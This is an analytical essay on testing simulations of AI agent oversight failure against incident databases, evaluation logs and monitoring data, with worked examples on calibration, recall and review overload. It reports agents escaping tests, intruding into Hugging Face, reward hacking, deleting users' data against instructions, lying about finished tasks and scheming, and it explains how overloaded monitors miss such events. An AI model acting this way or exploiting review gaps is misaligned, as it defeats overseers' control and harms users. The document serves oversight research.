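# Testing simulations of AI oversight failure against incident records, evaluation logs and deployment monitoring

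## Simulations of oversight failure and the records that could test them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act through tools such as a browser or a command line, and read the result. Oversight of an agent means that the people responsible for it can see what it is doing, understand it and intervene. Oversight can fail because agents work faster than people can read, and researchers have begun to simulate how. They create a simulated population of agents, monitors and reviewers and count what goes wrong. These counts follow from the simulation's assumptions, so researchers need to compare them with records of what real agents did to learn whether they also describe real agents. Those records are incomplete too.

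### Oversight and its failure

Oversight begins when the operator, the organisation that runs the agent, decides which files, accounts and networks the agent may touch. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, call this authorisation and treat it separately from oversight. A simulation still has to include it, because permissions determine how much is left for monitors and human reviewers to catch. Monitors are programs, often language models themselves, that read an agent's actions and raise an alert or halt the run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several forms of human review, including approval checkpoints, where the agent waits for a person's decision, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, on the ground that nobody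 can approve every action in a long chain. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, sort the same work into auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time and steering.

An oversight failure occurs when an AI system acts outside what its operator allows and the people or monitors meant to notice and stop it fail to do so. Reid and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any breakdown in checking that lets harmful or incorrect outcomes through. Their definition covers a reviewer who approves an agent's wrong tax calculation, but the narrower one does not, because the agent had permission to do the calculation.

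The narrower definition is based on the out-of-scope action, an action on something the operator did not authorise, whatever the agent's motive. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, splits the probability of such an action taking effect into two factors, *e* = *a* × *b*. The attempt rate, *a*, is the probability that an agent tries an out-of-scope action. The environment yield, *b*, is the probability that the attempt takes effect because nothing in the environment blocks it. Bouke cites an experiment in which one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so the yield per run was one half. Stronger restrictions in the environment might have brought the 41% close to zero without changing the 82%. Bouke points out that the split does not cleanly separate the agent from its environment, because a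 blocked agent may try something else next.

Recall is the share of real events that a monitor, auditor or reporting system catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. If monitors and reviewers had caught and halted 70% of the runs that made up the 41%, oversight would have failed in about 12% of all runs.

Recall is hard to judge from how active reviewers are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed level across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied considerably. Reid and colleagues describe more gradual declines in review. With automation bias, reviewers come to trust automated output and stop forming their own view. With decision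 fatigue, repeated approval requests lead them to approve by reflex. A simulation that gives reviewers a constant chance of catching each fault omits both problems, which is one reason to want data on real reviewers.

### Kinds of simulation

In an agent-based model, the researcher gives rules to many separate actors (AI agents, monitors, reviewers) and observes what their interaction produces. "Agent" here means any actor, human or artificial. Traditionally, the rules were explicit formulas or probabilities. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes newer versions in which a language model makes each actor's decisions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports one such model, in which agents that behaved well when questioned alone drifted into misaligned positions as a group.

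Other researchers leave out the individuals and write equations for how the shares of good and bad behaviour change, as the research group EleutherAI does for cooperative and uncooperative AI work. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes unsafe strategies in the terms used for epidemics, where a strategy arises in one agent, spreads to others and dies out where agents correct themselves. Researchers also use the Monte Carlo method to simulate chains of events. They assign a probability to each event, the computer draws at random whether it happens, and the output is the share of runs in which every event happened. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) uses this method to study agents escaping a test environment.

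These simulations all have inputs, parameters and outputs. SWARM, an agent-based model presented by Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrates all three. Inputs describe the situation. In SWARM's strict scenario, they are three honest agents, two opportunistic ones, one deceptive and one adversarial, a 25% chance that an auditor checks any given interaction, and a circuit breaker that freezes an agent whose running record becomes too harmful. Parameters are the numbers inside the rules, such as the weights SWARM gives to the four signals it uses to estimate the probability *p* that an interaction is beneficial (0.4 for progress on the task and 0.2 for each of the others). Outputs are the results, here the agents' total welfare and a "toxicity" score, which is the average of 1 − *p* over the interactions that went ahead.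 In SWARM, strict governance cut welfare by more than 40% without improving safety.

Aiersilan and Savitt had no data from any particular domain, so they set SWARM's weights by argument. A company's log also has no column for toxicity, so anyone checking SWARM's result against a real deployment would first have to decide which log entries correspond to toxicity.

### Calibration and held-out tests

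Calibration means choosing a simulation's parameters so that its output matches known data. In a small example from *From Spark to Fire* (2026), the experimenters seeded a message into a network of five language-model agents and followed it through five rounds of exchange. They then tried many pairs of values for the two rates in a spread model to find the pair whose predicted curve matched the observed one. The comparison covers only four points in time. With two adjustable rates and so few points, a close match is weak evidence that the model has the mechanism right, because the rates were chosen to produce a match. In a held-out test, which is stricter, the researcher fixes the parameters and then compares the simulation with data that was not used to build or calibrate it, such as the spread of a message through a differently connected network.

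Calibration may also run into a problem of identifiability, which means that the available data cannot distinguish different parameter values or different mechanisms. In the simplest epidemic equation, a share *s* of agents misbehaves. Each round, that share gains *βs*(1 − *s*) as misbehaving agents convert others, and loses *δs* as some recover. A small outbreak grows by about 30% a round whether *β* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.2 or *β* = 0.4 and *δ* = 0.1, so data from the early rounds cannot distinguish the two pairs of values. They produce different results only later, when the share levels off at 1 − *δ*/*β*, which is 60% for the first pair and 75% for the second. Bouke's two factors have the same problem. A record that contains only successful out-of-scope actions gives at best the product *a* × *b*, so a reckless agent under strong controls can look the same as a careful agent under weak ones.

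### The records and who holds them

Incident databases and investigations are the most public source of records. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 entries added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. The OECD's monitor, which gathers incidents and hazards from news articles, lists about 17,629. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers only agents and has 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 onwards. These counts differ so widely partly because the three catalogues have different criteria for inclusion. Investigations examine a single event in much more depth, but they depend on transcripts that the developer holds and may not share with outsiders.

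Evaluation logs come from tests in which an agent works through set tasks in a controlled environment. Developers, benchmark authors and government institutes hold these logs and mostly publish just the scores. Of the 102 multi-step evaluations that Bouke audited, 26 had released step-by-step trajectories in full or in part. Evaluators know how many tasks the agents attempted, which compilers of incident databases usually do not. But evaluators also choose the tasks, and their choice can exclude some kinds of failure. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a test suite whose 1,054 cases all begin with an attacker, and found 92 safety failures in the registry that involved no adversary. Comparing a simulation with InjecAgent results would not test whether it predicts such failures.

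Deployment monitoring produces telemetry, which is data recorded automatically while a deployed system runs, such as tool calls, approvals, interruptions and alerts. This data belongs to the developers and the companies that use the agents, and outsiders see only what they choose to publish. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies track approvals per hour, the time a reviewer spends on each item, how often reviewers override the agent, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The planted errors are especially useful to a modeller because they give a direct estimate of recall, at least for the kinds of errors planted.

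### Accidents known only from the newspaper

Suppose that a county has 1,000 car crashes in a year, 20 of them fatal, and that a researcher knows about them only from the local paper. The paper reports 18 of the fatal crashes and 30 of the other 980, so its recall (the share of crashes it reports) is 90% for fatal crashes, about 3% for the rest and 4.8% overall. From these 48 stories, the researcher would conclude that more than a third of crashes are fatal, when the true figure is 2%. The error comes from selection, which means that an event's chance of entering the record depends on what kind of event it is.

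The 500 million kilometres are the exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could have happened. Exposure is the denominator of a rate, and the newspaper does not print it. If twice as many stories appear the following year, driving may have become more dangerous, people may have driven twice as far, or the newspaper may have hired a second reporter. For agents, exposure might be measured in tasks, steps or hours of running time. The choice matters because an agent that takes 200 steps on a task has many more chances to go wrong than one that takes five.

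A researcher who wants to test a traffic simulation against the newspaper therefore needs an observation model, an explicit account of how real events become entries in a record or get lost on the way. For a crash to appear in the paper, someone has to call the police, a reporter has to read the police log, and an editor has to find room for the story. The researcher puts the simulated crashes through the same steps and compares the resulting stories with the printed ones. The test still depends on an accurate figure for the paper's recall, the share of crashes it reports. A simulation that produced 2,000 crashes would fit the same 48 stories if recall were 2.4%.

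In the Agent Incident Registry, a generative system's agent acted in 336 records, and 81 of those (24%) involved realized harm. This is a share of disclosed events. Reid and colleagues observe that general incident databases capture harms only once they are public, and that companies keep many of the failures they discover private to protect their reputations. The share of all out-of-scope actions that cause harm is therefore probably lower, but the registry can't be used to work out how much lower. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to attract more media attention but have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. That proportion could fall whether the number of incidents per task is rising, steady or falling.

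### Simulations and incidents in 2026

Almost all of the simulations described above date from 2026, and they can be compared with events from the same year. Bouke recounts that, between May and September, leading developers disclosed a series of cases in which their agents had exceeded approved limits, the largest being the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents in an OpenAI evaluation. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI treated that case as an early warning of loss of human control and called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) had already argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes were not sufficient for understanding such incidents.

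There is still no agreed real-world frequency to compare with simulated ones. Ozer and colleagues say that none exists for the kind of event they simulate. Experiments have not provided one either. Wu and colleagues found that agents did harm in 0 to 5% of normal tasks, and in 40 to 95% after the experimenters had inserted an unsafe course of action into the agents' working history, but they add that these results do not establish how often rare events occur naturally. Their benchmark of 20 scenarios is too small to measure rare events, since 5% is one scenario and seeing no harm in 20 independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 14%.

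Narrower tests are possible without an overall frequency, but a single missing field can prevent them. Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, models most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack as a crowd in which each agent responds to the state of the whole crowd rather than to particular agents. Evidence that agents that took assignments from a few coordinators attacked earlier or more often than otherwise similar agents would count against this assumption. The published timeline gives the hours at which each agent started, read the shared message board and attacked, but does not record assignments.

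## Stating a simulated prediction so that a record could contradict it

Before comparing a simulation with a particular record, a researcher can find a gap like the missing assignments in the Hugging Face timeline by restating the simulation's output as a prediction about the record's entries. To do this, the researcher defines what to count, marks which outputs the record could show, models how events come to be recorded, and decides in advance which result would count against the simulation.

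### What to count

"Oversight fails more often when traffic rises" is too vague for any record to contradict. A testable version specifies the event, the population, the time window and the unit of exposure. For example, it could be a prediction about the coding tasks that a company's agents finish in March: how many out-of-scope actions per million tasks will take effect and still be unidentified by reviewers at the end of April.

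The predicted event has to match how the record's compilers sort their cases. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which sorts incidents involving companies' AI agents by layers of control, assigns each incident to the earliest layer that could have interrupted it. Most oversight breakdowns go under Layer 1, because a tighter permission or an automatic cut-off would also have contained them. A researcher who relied on these main labels would miss most of the oversight failures. When every layer that played a part is counted, Layers 3 and 4 each appear in more than two thirds of incidents.

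The choice of population can change a rate by orders of magnitude. The AI developer Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and found three. It found a fourth in a batch that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from evaluations unrelated to hacking, and found the same four. The first search gives a rate of one in 47,000, and the last gives one in 120 million. Both are correct, but a simulation of agents in hacking tests should be compared with the rate for the narrower population.

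The fourth incident happened in January 2026 but came to light only in August, so a July count would have missed it. A prediction therefore needs to state both the period in which events happen and the date by which they must come to light.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example model are invented. A company's agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks a month. The attempt rate is 0.2% per task, which gives 2,000 out-of-scope attempts. The environment yield is 30%, so 600 of those attempts take effect. A monitor with 80% recall flags 1,600 of the attempts, including 480 of the 600 that took effect. Its 0.5% false-alarm rate adds 4,990 alerts about harmless tasks, for a total of 6,590 alerts a month.

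Reviewers can read 5,000 of the month's 6,590 alerts. They choose alerts at random and recognise every real event they read about, so they catch about 364 of the 480 effective events that the monitor flagged (480 × 5,000/6,590). They miss the other 116, along with 120 that the monitor never flagged, for a total of 236.

Now suppose that traffic doubles and the company hires no one.

| | First month | Traffic doubled | Can the operator see it? |
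|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | Yes |
| Out-of-scope attempts | 2,000 | 4,000 | No |
| Effective events | 600 | 1,200 | No |
| Alerts | 6,590 | 13,180 | Yes |
| Alerts read | 5,000 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Effective events caught | 364 | 364 | Yes |
| Effective events missed | 236 | 836 | No |

Oversight failures have risen three and a half times, and an incident log of caught events looks flat. The algebra shows why. Write *a* for the attempt rate, *b* for the environment yield, *r* for the monitor's recall, *f* for its false-alarm rate and *K* for the number of alerts that reviewers read. Then

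caught events = *K* × *abr* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

The fraction is the share of alerts that concern effective events, here 7.3%. The formula does not include the number of tasks. Once there are more alerts than reviewers can read, which happens at about 759,000 tasks a month in this example, extra traffic adds nothing to the log.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the same mechanism for institutions such as patent offices that review a growing volume of AI-written submissions. If *V* submissions arrive, each with a probability *p* of containing an error, and reviewers detect a share *d* of the errors, they find *Vpd* errors and miss *Vp*(1 − *d*). Overload lowers *d*. In the invented example, *d* falls from 61% to 30% as *V* doubles, so the number of errors found stays about the same. Naito calls the capacity limit behind this argument an uncalibrated hypothesis.

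Real review teams can read a far smaller share of flagged cases than the invented team does. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, or 0.05%, against 76% in the example's first month. Automated filters and AI-written summaries come before human review, so the 50 are not a random sample, and they could include most of the serious cases if the filters rank cases well. A researcher simulating such a company would have to replace the example's random choice with an estimate of how well the filters rank cases, but Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human review steps.

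### Hidden outputs and the observation model

The table's last column matters because a record can contradict only an output that somebody could have recorded. The operator cannot see the simulation's most interesting result, the 836 missed events. Even a logged outcome may not show what the researcher wants to know. In one case that Bouke analyses, an agent tried to stop but the software running it did not act on the attempt, so the logged outcome understates the agent's readiness to stop.

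Planted errors, which Reid and colleagues recommend for checking reviewers, can make a hidden output visible. Pistillo and colleagues would plant them throughout the agents' activity and measure the share that gets past both monitors and reviewers. In the invented example, that share would rise from 39% to 70% when traffic doubled, while the incident log would not change. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate how much is detected in real use, since people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

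For everything else, the researcher needs an observation model. A minimal one comes from medical statistics. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* calculates the share of patients whose records show a disease by adding the share who have it and are diagnosed to the share who are healthy but wrongly diagnosed. In the terms used here, the share of tasks that produce an alert is *ar* + (1 − *a*)*f*. With the invented numbers, this is 0.16% + 0.499%, or about 0.66%. That is more than three times the true attempt rate, and 76% of the alerts are false.

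The simulated events then pass through the observation model, as the simulated crashes did. Ecologists do something similar in the "virtual ecologist" approach, described in *Evaluating collinearity effects on species distribution models*, where they simulate both a species and the surveyors who count it. For oversight, the monitor, the queue and the reviewers take the surveyors' place. A match between the artificial log and the company's actual one would be weaker evidence for the simulation than a mismatch would be against it. *A quixotic view of spatial bias in modelling the distribution of species* notes that virtual species are better at rejecting candidate models than at supporting them.

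### Choosing the losing result in advance

The last step is to write down, before looking at the record, which result would count against the simulation. For the invented model, the prediction could be that if traffic doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the log will show between 328 and 400 caught events. The expected count is 364, and chance variation would keep the count within that range about 95% of the time. A count near 728 would contradict the model, because it would mean reviewers were still catching the same share of events as before.

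A count of 364 would not prove the model right, because the same number would result if agents had become half as likely to attempt an out-of-scope action and reviewers had kept pace with the traffic. Telling these explanations apart would take further data, such as the count of unread alerts. Writing the range down before seeing the log still matters, because a researcher who sees the log first can explain 364 as overload, 728 as good reviewing and 200 as better-behaved agents, and then no log could contradict the simulation.

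### Which predictions survive a poor record

Simulations yield several types of prediction, and an incomplete record damages some much more than others.

A **level** is an absolute number or rate, such as 600 effective events a month. An estimated level is only as accurate as the estimate of recall used to calculate it. A researcher who mistook the monitor's 80% recall for the whole system's and divided the 364 caught events by 0.8 would get 455 instead of 600. In the month with doubled traffic, the researcher would again get 455, although the true number was 1,200.

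A **ratio** compares two groups, and it can stay accurate even when many cases are missed, as long as the same share is missed in both groups. But false alarms quickly distort it. Suppose a second agent also carries out a million tasks but has an attempt rate of 0.4%, twice that of the first. The monitor produces 8,180 alerts for the second agent and 6,590 for the first, a ratio of only 1.24, because most alerts are false for both. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives a worked example of the same shrinkage in medical research, where a risk that is truly twice as high appears only 1.46 times as high when the records capture 90% of real cases and wrongly include 5% of the others.

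Human review can restore the ratio by removing false alarms, provided that recall is the same for both groups. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* tested this condition by simulation. With no false positives and equal detection, estimates of the vaccine's effect were off by 1 to 3%. When detection was 97.5% among vaccinated people and 92.5% among the rest, the error was 9%. The way a company organises its review queue can also make recall unequal. If the alerts about both agents go into one queue and reviewers draw from it at random, the caught events keep their true ratio of 2. If each agent has its own queue and reviewers read 5,000 alerts from each, they catch 587 events from the worse agent and 364 from the better one, a ratio of 1.61, because the worse agent produces more alerts and reviewers read a smaller share of them.

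An **ordering** is a prediction only of which group has the higher rate. It can still hold in the record when recall differs between the groups, up to a limit that the researcher can calculate. If one agent's true rate is twice another's, its rate will also be higher in a log of confirmed events unless the log captures less than half as large a share of its events as of the other agent's. If the true rates differ by only 10%, a small difference in recall can reverse the ordering.

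A **trend** is unreliable because reviewing capacity, monitors and reporting habits all change over time. In the invented example, dividing by exposure makes the trend more misleading, because caught events fall from 364 to 182 per million tasks, which looks like an improvement. The number of logged events can also fall even if the agents haven't changed. If the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 0.5% to 1% in the first month, reviewers would catch 207 events instead of 364. Public health officials faced the same problem in 2020. *Better public decisions on COVID-19* points out that the availability of tests partly determined the number of new cases, and *Course of the first month of the COVID 19 outbreak* raises the question of whether a slowdown in New York's confirmed infections at the end of March was real or a result of limited testing.

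A simulation can predict a **pattern among agents**, meaning who acts, after whom and alongside whom. *An Introduction to Agent Based Modelling and Simulation of Social Processes* reports the view that agent-based models predict patterns of this kind rather than single events. Suppose a simulation predicts that out-of-scope actions come in pairs because one agent copies another. If reviewers catch each event independently with a probability of 61%, they will see both members of only 44% of the pairs they notice at all. At 30%, the figure drops to 18%, and most of the copied actions they catch look isolated. Random misses cannot link unconnected events, so an excess of pairs in the log would still be evidence of copying. This inference fails if the misses are not random, as when investigators find one offending agent and then search its contacts, which makes linked cases easier to find than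 unlinked ones.

### A Monte Carlo study of escaping agents

Ozer and colleagues' September 2026 Monte Carlo study gives both levels and an ordering. In each simulated run, an external incident occurs only if the agent does five things in succession: takes a prohibited shortcut to a better score (reward hacking), gets out of its test environment, obtains working credentials, keeps its access long enough to act, and escapes detection until it has had an effect outside.

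Each stage has its own equation, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. For escape from the test environment, the sum is −2.2 + 2.1 × capability + 1.4 × isolation weakness. The computer draws each input at random from a distribution between 0 and 1. Agent capability averages 0.63 throughout. The four controls (isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation) each have an average strength of 0.29 in the "weak" configuration and 0.80 in the "layered" one. A third configuration strengthens only isolation, and a fourth only monitoring. Ozer and colleagues state that they chose all these distributions and weights by judgment and fitted none to data.

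With average inputs, the equations give five probabilities of about 36%, 53%, 46%, 32% and 75% under weak controls, and their product is 2.1%. Under layered controls the probabilities are about 36%, 35%, 25%, 21% and 33%, and their product is 0.23%. The full simulation, which varies the inputs over 100,000 runs per configuration, gives 2.5% under weak controls and 0.3% under layered controls. Isolation alone gives 1.9%, and monitoring alone gives 1.1%.

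Multiplying the stage probabilities assumes that, for given inputs, the stages fail independently. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, accepts such a product only with evidence of independence, such as separate code, data and vendors. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of a single misconfiguration that weakens several controls at once. If one fault made the last four stages certain to fail, an incident would require only reward hacking, and the incident rate would be 36%.

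To check that their finding did not depend on the chosen weights, Ozer and colleagues reran the simulation 300 times, each time multiplying every coefficient by a random factor between 0.75 and 1.25. Layered controls had the lowest incident rate and weak controls the highest in all 300 runs. This was close to guaranteed, because these factors cannot change a weight's sign. A stronger control therefore lowers the risk in every run, and the layered configuration has the strongest controls of every kind. The signs don't determine whether isolation alone or monitoring alone has the lower incident rate, and Ozer and colleagues do not report how often their original result for that comparison held. Their ranking of the inputs by influence also follows the equations closely. Capability ranks first and appears in four of the five equations, monitoring weakness ranks second and appears in two, and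 every other input appears in one.

Robustness of this kind shows that a conclusion follows from a family of similar models. It is not evidence about the world, because the real process may lie outside that family, as one does in the invented example. A more sensitive monitor, with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, would raise the number of alerts to 21,860. Reviewers could read fewer than a quarter of them and would catch 130 effective events instead of 364, so the more sensitive monitor would make oversight worse. None of the 300 perturbed models allows for this, because none has a review queue. The narrow interval around the weak-controls rate, 2.40% to 2.60%, has the same limitation, since it measures only the chance variation between runs. A hundred times as many runs would make it ten times narrower but add no information about real agents.

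Ozer and colleagues make one comparison with outside data. In a 2024 laboratory experiment by Denison and colleagues, language models tampered with their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.137%. Ozer and colleagues grant that the two settings are not equivalent, and conclude only that their simulated range is "not obviously incompatible" with this rate and not off by orders of magnitude. Even this is generous, because the laboratory rate lies below the whole simulated range and the simulated figure for weak controls is 18 times as high. They also did not state beforehand what figure would have counted as incompatible.

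A larger problem is that the two percentages measure different events. Tampering with a reward is a prohibited way to get a better score, so it resembles the first stage of the simulation, and the laboratory trials did not require an agent to escape onto a network, obtain credentials or attack an outside organisation. The 0.137% should therefore be compared with the simulated 36% for reward hacking, which is about 260 times as high. Replacing the 36% with 0.137% would cut the weak-controls product from 2.1% to 0.008%. Because the laboratory models were also older and had different tasks, the comparison neither supports the simulation nor counts against it.

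A usable test would first have to define the unit of exposure, because a "run" has no fixed equivalent outside the simulation. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message channel took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. That is about 58% of the agents on the channel if each agent counts as a run, but only one incident among an unknown number of evaluations if each evaluation does.

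The simulation also counts an incident only if detection fails until the harm is done, so an operator's live alerts cannot supply the count. It has to come from victims or from later searches of transcripts. Companies with strong monitoring will probably find a larger share of their own past incidents in such searches, which works against the predicted ordering. Weak controls produce 8.3 times as many simulated incidents as layered ones, so that part of the ordering would survive a large difference in the share found. Isolation alone produces only 1.7 times as many as monitoring alone. If companies that rely on monitoring found 1.7 times as large a share of their incidents as companies that rely on isolation, the two groups would look the same. Ozer and colleagues recommend calibrating single stages in controlled cyber-range experiments, where the researcher sets the controls and can count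 every attempt. The researcher can easily state in advance that the prediction fails if agents escape as often from a well-isolated environment as from a poorly isolated one.

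## Using incident databases: how a count is made and what it can test

The compilers of an incident database record public events that fit their rules and that they have time to process. They cannot count every attempt, as a researcher on a cyber range can. A researcher who knows how events become entries can still use the counts to test some predictions.

### Four public databases

Human editors compile the AI Incident Database, mainly from press reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. By mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the database's front page was 1828.

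Few of these entries concern agents. Atherton, who edits the database's quarterly roundups, put 7 of the 109 entries added from February to April 2026 under agentic and operational failures. For May to July, Atherton put 11 of 148 under a similar heading. This looks like a rise, but the later heading also covers cybersecurity, which had a separate group of five in the earlier batch. On the same basis, the number went from 12 to 11. Some of the 11 are not oversight failures either, since at least three concern criminals who used AI as a tool. A clearer candidate is the case of Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, whose OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete her emails despite her commands to stop. (OpenClaw is open-source software for running agents.)

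The OECD's automated *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects news articles, groups them into events and uses AI to explain why each event qualifies. Its total, about 19,660 by early December 2026, includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not done so. Of 17 consecutive entries dated 4 and 5 December, 11 were hazards, among them an investor's warning about human extinction and Tesla's plans for self-driving cars. Two of the 17 described the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The next entry was the only one about agents. It reported that the European Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from tests, so the entry was new but concerned older events. In September, the monitor listed a story about agents that undermined human oversight in simulated environments, and a researcher who included that entry would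 be testing one simulation against another.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that language models sort reports from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity. The tracker therefore does not provide a separate count. An older overview, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, puts 35% of incidents under malicious actors and 22% under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", a heading much broader than oversight failure. When two experts independently rated the severity of 10 incidents, their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a prediction about "severe" incidents could pass or fail depending on who rated them.

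The Agent Incident Registry is the incident database closest to this subject. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. They required each record to have a source they could retrieve and a verbatim quotation from it. More than half of the records (285) are vulnerabilities or demonstrations reported by researchers, and only five of those involved realized harm. The records closest to oversight failures are the 82 (17%) in which an agent acted and no adversary triggered the event. But for 390 records, the sources do not describe how any safeguard performed, so the registry cannot show how often monitors or reviewers failed.

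### From event to entry

The route from event to entry is an observation model with five factors:

reported count = exposure × event rate × P(noticed) × P(disclosed) × P(catalogued).

Each probability applies only to events that passed the previous step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents carry out a billion tasks and oversight fails once in every 100,000, giving 10,000 failures. If people later notice 20% of those failures (2,000) and disclose 5% of the ones they notice (100), and the editors catalogue 30% of the disclosed failures, the database gains 30 entries.

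As with the newspaper's crash stories, a doubling to 60 entries the next year could come from a change in any of the factors. A researcher who knows each of the three probabilities only to within a factor of three, up or down, can estimate from a single year's 30 entries only that there were between 370 and 270,000 failures.

**Noticing** an oversight failure is particularly difficult because it has already got past monitors and reviewers. It can enter a database only if someone discovers it afterwards. A user soon notices a deleted folder but may never check whether an agent has given itself an extra permission. Databases will therefore tend to overrepresent deletions relative to less visible changes.

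Disclosure depends partly on legal risk. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), drawing on eight years of running the AI Incident Database, which he founded, argues that companies have not shared their incidents because a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". He thinks governments collect little because data that could increase powerful companies' liability is politically harder to gather than data on security flaws. Existing reporting laws cover only the most serious cases.

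Victims sometimes disclose incidents themselves. Incident 1828 entered the AI Incident Database after the research organisation Epoch AI published an account of agents that had tried to exploit its website during a safety-testing firm's evaluation. A victim less interested in AI might have treated the activity as ordinary hacking.

News interest also affects the count, because journalists favour stories that are new, emotional or deadly. Incidents where an agent exceeds its permissions in a company's code repository usually have none of these qualities.

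**Cataloguing** depends on what editors look for and how much they can process. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million inhabitants. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, so their registry probably misses events reported only in other languages. Cataloguing can also be slow. The attempted deletion of Yue's emails on 23 February received its incident number more than two months later, and a wrongful arrest from 2021 entered the database in the same batch.

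Editors must also decide what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues describe failures that the same system repeats for many users, and harms that continue for years without a clear beginning or end. In the Agent Incident Registry, a campaign gets one record however many victims it had. If a simulation counts every out-of-scope action, researchers would have to group those actions in the same way before comparing the totals.

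Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the count. Without their merging step, Kumar and colleagues would have had 24% more records. The count also depends heavily on a few prolific publishers. One security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system's agent acted. If that site had closed, this part of the registry would have been 22% smaller, even though agents behaved no differently.

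The compilers warn against inferring totals. Atherton writes that clusters in the database partly reflect what the editors happened to research, and do not measure how often harm occurred in a place or period. The public page of Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) states, "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." Kumar and colleagues point out that reports to NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system also cannot establish a total frequency or a stable trend. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that even the AI Incident Database's figures for earlier years are still growing or shifting as editors revise them. A researcher who states a prediction about a count should therefore specify which dated copy of the database will be used to test it.

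### Scheming-related incidents on X

Some researchers have bypassed the press and the editors by going directly to users' posts. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience looked for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which requires only the covertness or the misaligned goal. Examples include openly ignoring an instruction and lying about having finished a task. The first is much closer to an out-of-scope action.

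They collected posts from X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 and narrowed them down in four steps:

1. A keyword search found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model, with instructions to keep anything doubtful, passed 183,420 of them.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence and a mundane explanation less plausible than a scheming-related one. This left 895 posts.
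4. Software grouped posts about the same event, and a manual review corrected the larger groups. The result was 698 incidents.

Most of the 698 only just qualified, with 516 scoring 5. Raising the threshold to 6 would leave 182. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale similar to the one MIT used, they agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. This is reassuring about the scores in general, but a check on 52 posts could not detect a false-alarm rate as low as 0.2%. At that rate, the model would wrongly give a score of 5 or more to about 367 of the 183,420 posts, which is equal to 41% of the 895.

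Grouping the posts was also difficult. The attempted deletion of Yue's emails accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, which the method correctly reduced to one incident. But the software also merged six unrelated cases in which Claude had deleted users' data, and the reviewers had to separate them. They then split a group of five posts about Replit, a coding platform, into five incidents. By their own descriptions, two of the posts concern the deletion of one production database, two concern the wiping of one codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The database deletion also appears to be the one Kumar and colleagues date to July 2025, three months before the study period began. These errors barely affect a total of 698, but they show that the study sometimes dates an incident by when somebody posted about it.

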